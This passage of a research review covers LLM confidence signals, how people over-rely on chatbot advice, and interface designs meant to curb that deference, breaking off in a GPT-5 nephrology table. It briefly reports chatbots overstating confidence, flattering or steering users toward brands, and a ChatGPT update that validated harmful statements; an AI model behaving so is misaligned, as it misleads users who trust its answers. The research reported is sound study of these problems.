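A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and software can read these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For questions with short written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". Probabilities like these can match accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions. They are harder to interpret in ordinary prose, where a word may have a low probability only because another would do as well. For example, "safe" may have a low probability in an answer about medicines because "fine" is also likely, even if words meaning "unsafe"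 are very unlikely.

A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, and the reply is easy to read. But the reply is also generated text, and models tend to overstate their confidence.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If three of five answers say that two medicines are safe together and two say they are dangerous, the user should trust none of them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, note that comparing answers by meaning handles synonyms but is slow and costly. The method also misses mistakes that a model makes every time. Such mistakes caused roughly half of the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured.

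### Whether models act on their own doubts

A person who is only 60 per cent sure that two drugs are safe together would usually hesitate to recommend them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models do the same. They told models that a right answer would earn one point, that a wrong one would lose λ points and that declining to answer would cost nothing. For a model with confidence *c*, answering pays on average if

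$$c - \lambda(1 - c) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

A model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when the penalty is one point, and more than 99 per cent sure when the penalty is 100 points. The 50 per cent threshold also applied to the people Marcoccia and colleagues paid.

The models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 88.8 per cent. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

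Wang and colleagues then used the formula to decide, from each model's stated confidence, whether to answer or decline. On the same exam, with penalties of ten points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not acted on. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, so their stated confidence was still too high.

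This result suggests that merely mentioning a penalty to existing models has little effect. It doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want developers to change the tests that guide training. A chatbot may therefore express serious doubt and still recommend something, leaving the user to decide whether the doubt is a reason to reject the advice.

### Whether "unlikely" means the same to a model and a reader

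Chatbots usually express doubt in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain", and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. Models and people differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37, though people have always disagreed with each other about this word.

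Models also tended to assign higher probabilities than people to "unlikely" and "improbable". If a chatbot writes that a side effect is unlikely, a patient may imagine a smaller risk than the model would assign to that word. The models' probabilities for "likely" and "probable" were somewhat higher than people's too, so a patient might underestimate how sure the model is that a treatment will work. Petridis and colleagues tested the words in isolation, so we don't know how closely these probabilities match the way models use the words in real answers.

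Duan and colleagues tested how well a model's expressions of doubt predict whether its answers are right. They asked models to include these expressions in their answers, then gave each one the score between 0 and 1 that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" scored 0.36, while people in earlier studies had put it at about 0.85. "I think" scored 0.71, so it was a better sign of a right answer. These scores are not accuracy rates, and they are rough, since plain "likely" scored exactly zero. GPT-4o is also an old model. But on this evidence, a reader who took its words at face value would often have chosen the wrong answers to check.

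### How readers respond to "I'm not sure"

Readers respond strongly to expressions of doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how many people would rely on an answer depending on how it began:

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
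| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each experiment had only 25 people, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is just four people, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt help people decide. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". People who saw the first-person doubt agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no doubt. An exploratory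 analysis suggested that they rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers attached the doubt at random, to right and wrong answers alike. It told people nothing about which answers were wrong. Suppose it had simply lowered the follow rate from 80 to 60 per cent for every answer. With an AI that is right half the time, people would have got 50 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right in either case:

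$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

To become more accurate, people had to reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many extra right ones. The chatbot's stated doubt probably led some of them to look for other evidence and so find the mistakes.

Expressing doubt regardless of whether the answer is right would be a bad way to design a real chatbot. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the same drop in how often people follow it, from 80 to 60 per cent, would reduce their accuracy from 77 to 59 per cent. Nineteen out of every 20 doubtful phrases would accompany a right answer, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

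### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers and colleagues matched the doubt expressed in an answer to the model's confidence in it. In their experiments, 301 people read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and each of the three models answered between 50 and 63 per cent of them correctly.

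When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The models' internal probabilities were better calibrated than people's estimates and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls these differences the "calibration gap" and the "discrimination gap". The explanations did not convey information about accuracy that software could read from the internal probabilities.

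The researchers then varied the explanations, using three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when the extra text didn't make it more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. A company could help readers by putting the model's internal confidence into words, and perhaps by shortening explanations. But this experiment measured how likely people thought each answer was to be right, and people don't always act on such beliefs, as the behavior of the scientists who used PaperTrail showed.

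### Coloured numbers and coloured words

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a language model. Those with the model took about half as long. They did as well as the search-engine group on the four easy comparisons, but on the fifth, where the model tended to give a wrong figure for one car, only 47 per cent chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of the search-engine group. The two groups still rated their tools as about equally reliable.

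In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model with or without coloured highlighting. One group saw measurements in the answer highlighted in red if their probability was 50 per cent or less, and another also saw the rest highlighted in green. On the comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53 per cent with red only and 58 per cent with red and green.

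People improved mainly because they asked follow-up questions. Among those with highlighting who began by asking the model to make the whole comparison, 5 out of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the previous task, where the model's answers were mostly right, and 15 out of 31 did so in the task where it tended to be wrong. The highlighting led people to check more where they needed to, as a good confidence signal should, but more than four in ten still chose the wrong car.

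Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) got much less encouraging results with 192 people in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. They could open its links or use a search box. One group saw no confidence information, a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

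| Confidence information | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so people did not become more selective about which answers they accepted. None of the displays measurably changed how many questions people got right.

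The step-by-step scores made people less sure of their own answers but also less likely to check. People who saw the scores opened links for 31.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 55.7 per cent for people who saw no confidence information. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that users may treat such a display as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

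The search results can be read more favourably. People with the step-by-step scores ran a web search for about 16 per cent of right answers and 34 per cent of wrong ones. People with no confidence information searched for about 34 per cent of answers overall, with no clear difference between right and wrong ones. The scores may therefore have saved people some unnecessary searches while leaving most of the useful ones. If so, it is disappointing that the remaining searches didn't lead to more correct answers.

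### What people take "85 per cent confident" to mean

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 79 per cent considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice. Yet asking a chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways they checked its answers.

In the same researchers' experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. People who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when that confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference, so a false claim of confidence could cancel out whatever ability people had to spot a mistake. Both effects were small, and the experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they followed the advice.

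Part of the problem may be that people interpret confidence scores differently. Some of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One used it to judge "how much research I should put in myself", as designers presumably hope. Another took high confidence as proof that the chatbot had already checked the answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A high score will lead someone who reads it this way to check less, even if it is well calibrated.

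Confidence labels can also hurt the company that uses them. After people learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points with a high-confidence label and 0.41 with a low-confidence one. Companies therefore have some reason not to exaggerate confidence scores, but only if users discover the mistakes, which they often don't.

### Why doubt helped in some experiments and not in others

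The quality of the confidence signal probably explains much of the difference between the results for cars and for medical questions. Spatharioti and colleagues set up their experiment so that the model's mistakes would usually come with low confidence, and they coloured only measurements. A car's cargo space has one correct value, so a low probability for that number is good evidence that it may be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded all kinds of words, many of which could have had a low probability just because a synonym would have worked as well. They took the single score and the step-by-step scores from the model's own statements and deliberately didn't correct them for overconfidence. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers.

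The position of the warning also matters. In the car experiment, the red number was part of the calculation that determined the choice. When shading is scattered through a medical explanation, readers can't tell from it which word the conclusion depends on, and some participants called it "visual noise". The shading may also have made the unshaded words look as though they had been checked, which would explain why agreement rose.

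Finally, users of the car tool could usually get the right figure by asking again, because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the difficult task. A patient who asks a real chatbot about verapamil twice may get a wrong answer both times. The medical questions were hard to settle even with a search engine. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. In such cases, a warning helps people notice that an answer may be wrong but doesn't give them a way to correct it.

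Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues also used hard medical questions and an AI that was right half the time, yet people became more accurate. A plain "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer may be harder to overlook or misread than a diagram or a shaded word. The later experiment was also smaller, with 48 people in each group compared with about 100, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Nearly all of its participants had a university degree, and many already doubted AI answers, so a warning had less to add.

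A good current chatbot makes far fewer mistakes than people saw in these experiments. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and marks 50 as doubtful, including 15 of the wrong ones. The other 35 warnings would be false alarms, and users might well grow tired of them. Checking the marked answers would still be worthwhile, because 30 per cent of them would be wrong, compared with 3 per cent of all answers. The other 15 mistakes would be among the 950 unmarked answers, which users might accept more readily than if the chatbot had never given warnings.

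## How extra steps, the order of advice and a friendly tone change deference

People can ignore a confidence label, so some designers change what users must do before accepting an answer. Designers can also change when the advice appears and how the chatbot talks. The patient asking about verapamil might have to write down a guess before seeing the answer, or the chatbot might first ask about their other illnesses.

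### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a routine, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on decisions about nutrition. They tried three designs:

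- **Answering first.** People gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Someone who has already reasoned through a question has something to compare the advice with.
- **Asking for the advice.** The AI's suggestion stayed hidden until people requested it, so those who could manage alone need never see it.
- **Waiting for it.** The suggestion appeared after a delay, which left time to think.

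These designs reduced overreliance more than only explaining the AI's suggestions did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and Ghosh and colleagues note that people often found the designs frustrating or cumbersome. The designs also helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thought. Shaw and Nave found that people who get less enjoyment from thinking follow more wrong advice, so the people most prone to overreliance may benefit least from cognitive forcing.

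Forcing designs, which add steps to make people think harder, don't always work. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three such designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One plausible reason is that extra thought helps only if it can reveal the mistake, and few people can work out by thinking harder whether a patient will become violent.

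The same difficulty affects ordinary questions to a chatbot. A patient who knows nothing about verapamil can only write down a guess if asked to answer first. Having to ask for advice isn't much of an obstacle either, since people open a chatbot to ask, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that deference changed little when advice appeared without a request. People also answered first in many of the experiments where they followed wrong advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study gave their own diagnosis first, and some still abandoned a correct one.

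### Questions about the AI's plan

A chatbot may list the steps it will take before it writes a report. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about such a plan would help people judge the result. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. An AI had produced a plan and a draft for each task. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

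One group had to pick a step and identify an assumption the AI had made. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether people had spotted the errors.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. That difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. But neither group differed measurably from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the main comparison doesn't show that either question was better than no question.

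A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of an accurate judgement compared with clicking "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45). But its ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, and the tasks with errors, which had been the hardest, appear as the easiest. The statistical model may therefore have been predicting mistakes instead of accurate judgements. If so, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake, which would be good evidence for the design. If the model was described correctly, looking for assumptions made people worse at the task.

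The extra questions did not measurably increase the mental effort people reported. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful than the other, but those who answered it accepted more faulty drafts than any other group. A company that chose between the two questions by asking its users would therefore have picked the worse one.

### When a warning appears

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors chatbot conversations and warns the user when a second AI detects manipulation, such as flattery or a push towards a particular brand. They divided 150 people into five groups, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. One group had no help, two learned about these tactics beforehand, and two received warnings during the conversation. In each pair, one group had to write a reply to the tool before continuing.

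People without help followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received warnings during the conversation without having to reply followed 53.7 per cent. Those who had to reply to the warnings followed 63.0 per cent, which was not clearly different from either of the other figures. Learning about the tactics beforehand had no measurable effect. The groups were small, so requiring a reply may have had some benefit that was not detected, but there is no sign that it worked better than a warning alone.

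Warnings changed people's behaviour but did not measurably change how much manipulation they noticed. Across all five groups, 80 per cent of participants never marked a message as manipulative, and people who received warnings did not report greater awareness afterwards. They may have deferred to the warning tool instead of the chatbot. That is an improvement if the tool is right, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information.

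### Less deference and better deference

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three milder designs on 400 people. Each person tried two hard questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the law school questions, the researchers showed wrong advice half the time.

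The first group saw plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a standing disclaimer, which told them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their circumstances. The third saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it. On the jar questions, for example, it left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves.

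The table covers law school questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Design | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

All three designs reduced overreliance, though the disclaimer's effect was borderline. A company that measured only overreliance would choose the implied answer or the highlighting, but people who saw those designs also switched to correct advice less often than people who saw plain advice. Those drops could be due to chance. If they are real, much of the apparent gain comes from people following advice less often, whether it is right or wrong.

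Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a design lowers the follow rate by *w* percentage points for wrong advice and by *g* points for right advice, and the AI is right in a share *p* of the cases where it disagrees with the user. The design then leads to more appropriate decisions only if

$$(1-p)\,w > p\,g, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{w}{w+g}$$

With *w* at 18 and *g* at 14, highlighting words helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56 per cent of disagreements. For the implied answer, the threshold is about 70 per cent. If the AI were right in 95 of 100 disagreements and people switched at the same rates, those given plain advice would decide appropriately about 65 times, those given implied answers 58 times and those given highlighting 53 times. A design that seems to protect people when the AI is wrong half the time could therefore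 do harm with a good current chatbot, unless following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

The disclaimer lowered the follow rate for wrong advice without lowering it for right advice. It was the only design that clearly improved appropriate reliance, which the researchers measured by dividing the follow rate for right advice by the follow rate for wrong advice. The ratio was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 without it.

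This is odd, because the same disclaimer appeared under every answer, right or wrong. Perhaps it made participants reread the argument, and the law school questions contained everything they needed to find the flaw. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared this ratio with the plain-advice group's a dozen times, counting three ways of scoring the jar estimates, and only this comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

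Other evidence on disclaimers is less encouraging. A review by Blanchard and colleagues concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one study they cite, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Participants in the 400-person experiment also answered only four questions each, which gave them little time to get used to the disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a particular AI tends to fail. In another study they cite, such descriptions helped people in three fields catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

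None of the three designs clearly improved appropriate reliance on advice in the jar estimates. With the implied answer, 57 per cent of people moved at least slightly towards advice that would not have improved their estimate, compared with 85 per cent of those who saw plain advice. But they were also less likely to move towards advice that would have improved it (67 per cent, compared with 91 per cent). Some people probably skipped the calculation and kept their first guess.

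Participants rated all three designs as less helpful than plain advice, and the highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate. On the jar questions, people with implied answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess. The disclaimer took the least extra time, which helps explain why companies use it most often.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

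Chatbots increasingly ask for details before they answer. This could help a patient who didn't think to mention their kidney disease, but answering questions may also make people feel that the chatbot has dealt with everything important.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. The instructions listed requirements that the recommendation had to meet. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the chatbot might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a lock that matched their answer but would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. The requirements stayed on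 the screen, so people could catch the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and less need to double-check. Their general trust in the chatbot was not measurably higher.

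People who answered questions first accepted more recommendations, and the rise was similar for right and wrong ones. Part of that rise is reasonable, because their recommendations fitted their preferences, while everyone else got options chosen at random. Someone given a random option might reject a faulty recommendation because they wanted a different lock, without noticing the problem with the delivery date. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the mistake, people accepted it 66 per cent of the time if they had answered questions and 57 per cent if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

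Comparing mistakes within the group that answered the questions gives better evidence that the questions reduced scrutiny. People in this group pointed out mistakes 23 per cent of the time when the chatbot had asked about that part of the decision, and 37 per cent of the time when it had not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or may read less critically when a recommendation reflects what they have just said. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

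After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the mistake accepted the faulty paragraph only 24 per cent of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem accepted it 90 per cent of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92 per cent). People may misremember what they suspected, but on these figures a vague doubt did almost nothing to stop them accepting the mistake, which suggests that general warnings may not help much.

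### Friendly, fluent and polite chatbots

A chatbot's manner is also part of its design. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested more and less conversational versions of an AI health assistant on 477 people. Each person sent the assistant one question from a list, received false information, and rated how credible it was. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry's Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

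People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by saying that people often assume machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to see the assistant this way, which removes one reason to doubt it.

The experiment also tested ways of encouraging people to check. Participants saw either no such feature, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, or a compulsory version of that button. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the option checked, according to McVerry, and they were less likely to accept the false claims. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, though this can't explain any effect of the compulsory button.

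Half is far more than the 1 per cent of visits in which people clicked a link in a Google summary. Participants knew they were testing a new product and asked it only one question, so they had more reason to try the button than someone asking their tenth question of the day. The button was also presented as doing the checking for them, whereas a link leads to a page they must read. The button's effect on trust is harder to judge because every answer was false, so any design that lowered trust would have looked beneficial, even one that lowered it equally for true answers.

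According to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, from Radboud University in the Netherlands, people rated an eloquent AI that gave wrong information as highly as a curt AI that gave correct answers. The university concludes that fluent language made the faulty chatbot just as credible. If so, fluency offset any penalty for its mistakes. But the ratings would also be equal if people had noticed neither the style nor the mistakes. Telling these explanations apart requires ratings of an eloquent AI that is right and a curt one that is wrong.

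Credibility ratings don't show whether people would follow the advice, but some evidence on tone measures behaviour. Yazan and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot increased agreement with wrong answers. Politeness may have the opposite effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people complete a difficult quiz with a chatbot whose politeness varied, and concluded that politeness made them less susceptible to its false answers. Warmth, fluency and politeness are different qualities, so a company that wants to reduce overreliance can't assume that a colder chatbot is safer.

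### Why companies might not use these designs

Users tend to prefer the designs that protect them least from undue deference. They rated cognitive forcing poorly, found all three designs in the 400-person experiment less helpful than plain advice, and were more satisfied with a chatbot whose questions led them to check less. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction will therefore tend to increase deference, even unintentionally. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied would also tend to increase it.

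There is little direct evidence of how companies make these choices. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic product documentation that describes clarifying questions, so both companies already use a design that users like and that can reduce scrutiny. But these questions also improve the answers, which is reason enough to adopt them. OpenAI has also acted against a pleasing design at least once. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount that it withdrew a ChatGPT update after the chatbot began to excessively validate users' harmful or delusional statements.

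Legal liability gives companies another reason to care about wrong answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues infer from this and similar cases that warning users about possible errors gives an organisation only limited protection. If courts continue to rule this way, companies will have more reason to prevent mistakes, but they may do so by improving the chatbot without changing the user's role.

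Users' dislike of extra steps is not always shortsighted. Suppose a forcing step takes 20 seconds and the chatbot is wrong 3 times in 100. Over 100 answers the step costs about 33 minutes. If it lowers the follow rate for wrong advice by 19 percentage points, as the implied answers did on the law school questions, it prevents about 0.57 mistakes:

$$3 \times 0.19 = 0.57$$

That is nearly an hour of the user's time for each mistake avoided, before counting any right answers they reject.

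It would make more sense to add the step only where a mistake could be serious. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could follow a recommendation by asking the user to compare it with their most important requirements. The patient might have to check the leaflet's list of interactions before the chatbot continued, while someone asking about a film would get an answer at once. Hospitals and employers could also require such steps in the tools they buy for staff, since they bear some of the consequences of mistakes and don't depend on each user's approval. A company selling a chatbot to the public has less freedom, because a patient who finds the extra step annoying can ask a competitor's chatbot instead.

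## Whether people with the final say decide better than the AI alone

Extra steps and warnings are worthwhile only if the person then decides better than the AI would alone. People who want a human to keep the final say often assume that a reviewer will catch the AI's errors. Defenders of deference reply that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. Reviewers in the same experiment can correct some errors and introduce others, so they improve on the AI only if they correct more than they introduce.

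The skin doctors who used CORA, the assistant that cites its sources, show how the balance can turn out. They became much more accurate with its help, but Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. A doctor who accepted every answer would have matched that. The real doctors saved 31 decisions by sticking to a right answer when CORA was wrong, and lost 67 by ending up wrong when CORA was right:

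$$644 + 31 - 67 = 608$$

That leaves 608 right answers, or 82.6 per cent, so the doctors with CORA did worse than CORA alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

This pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis comes close to testing what happens when people have the final say.

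The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the pair} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

A positive figure means that the person and the AI together did better than whatever the researchers compared them with.

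| Person and AI together, compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| – in choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| – in open-ended creative tasks | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices is clear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts, such as filling in the details of an image, which a person can leave to the AI.

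The comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because researchers know which party was better only after measuring both, and picking the higher of two imprecise scores tends to overstate how well that party performs. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

Most of those experiments predate chatbots like today's. In October 2026 the same team published an update restricted to generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked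 only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody has found. Still, the two analyses found effects in the same direction, and they share almost no studies.

### Why a pair can beat the person and lose to the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper describes two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on both. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. When they identified birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

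People could have reached 69 per cent on the hotel reviews without any ability to tell when the AI was wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would disagree on about 48 reviews in 100, with the AI right on 33 and the person on 15. Someone who sided with the AI in a random 78 per cent of those disagreements would score

$$0.55 + 0.78 \times (0.33 - 0.15) \approx 0.69$$

They would beat their own unaided score because they usually followed a better adviser, and fall short of the AI because they sometimes didn't.

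Siding with the AI at random cannot explain the bird result, because it could not have raised people above 81 per cent, the score they would get by ignoring the AI. To reach 90 per cent, they must often have recognised whether they or the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review will help least where the AI is most accurate, as the earlier calculation of a review threshold also implied.

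Someone who is less accurate than the AI overall can still have knowledge the AI lacks. *RareLens* (2026), a study of an AI for rare diseases, found that doctors did better with the model's help but still did worse than the model alone. It also cites earlier work in which collaboration helped most when people and models made different mistakes.

People in these experiments may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether a decision had been right. People who got both this feedback and explanations from the AI tended to do better with the AI than the better of the two did alone, while those who got explanations without feedback tended to do worse. These comparisons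 are between different experiments, so feedback may not be the cause.

Dividing a task between a person and an AI may also work better than giving the person the final say over every answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results than those without it.

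### Doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-5

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference works, while the rest had only the reference works. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and suggested next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

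The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The comparison favours GPT-4 in some respects. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 doctors used such models less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one. The scoring also rewarded doctors for writing out the evidence on each diagnosis, which is effortless for a language model but takes up a doctor's limited time. And clinicians had already written a tidy summary of each case, so the model never had to question a patient. Goh and colleagues say that their results don't justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor.

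Doctors in that trial didn't record an answer before consulting GPT-4, so we can't tell from the scores whether they rejected its good advice or never obtained it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, distinguished between these possibilities. They gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from the newer GPT-5 and could revise their answer.

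| | Right diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| Doctors with GPT-5, before its suggestion | 25.4% |
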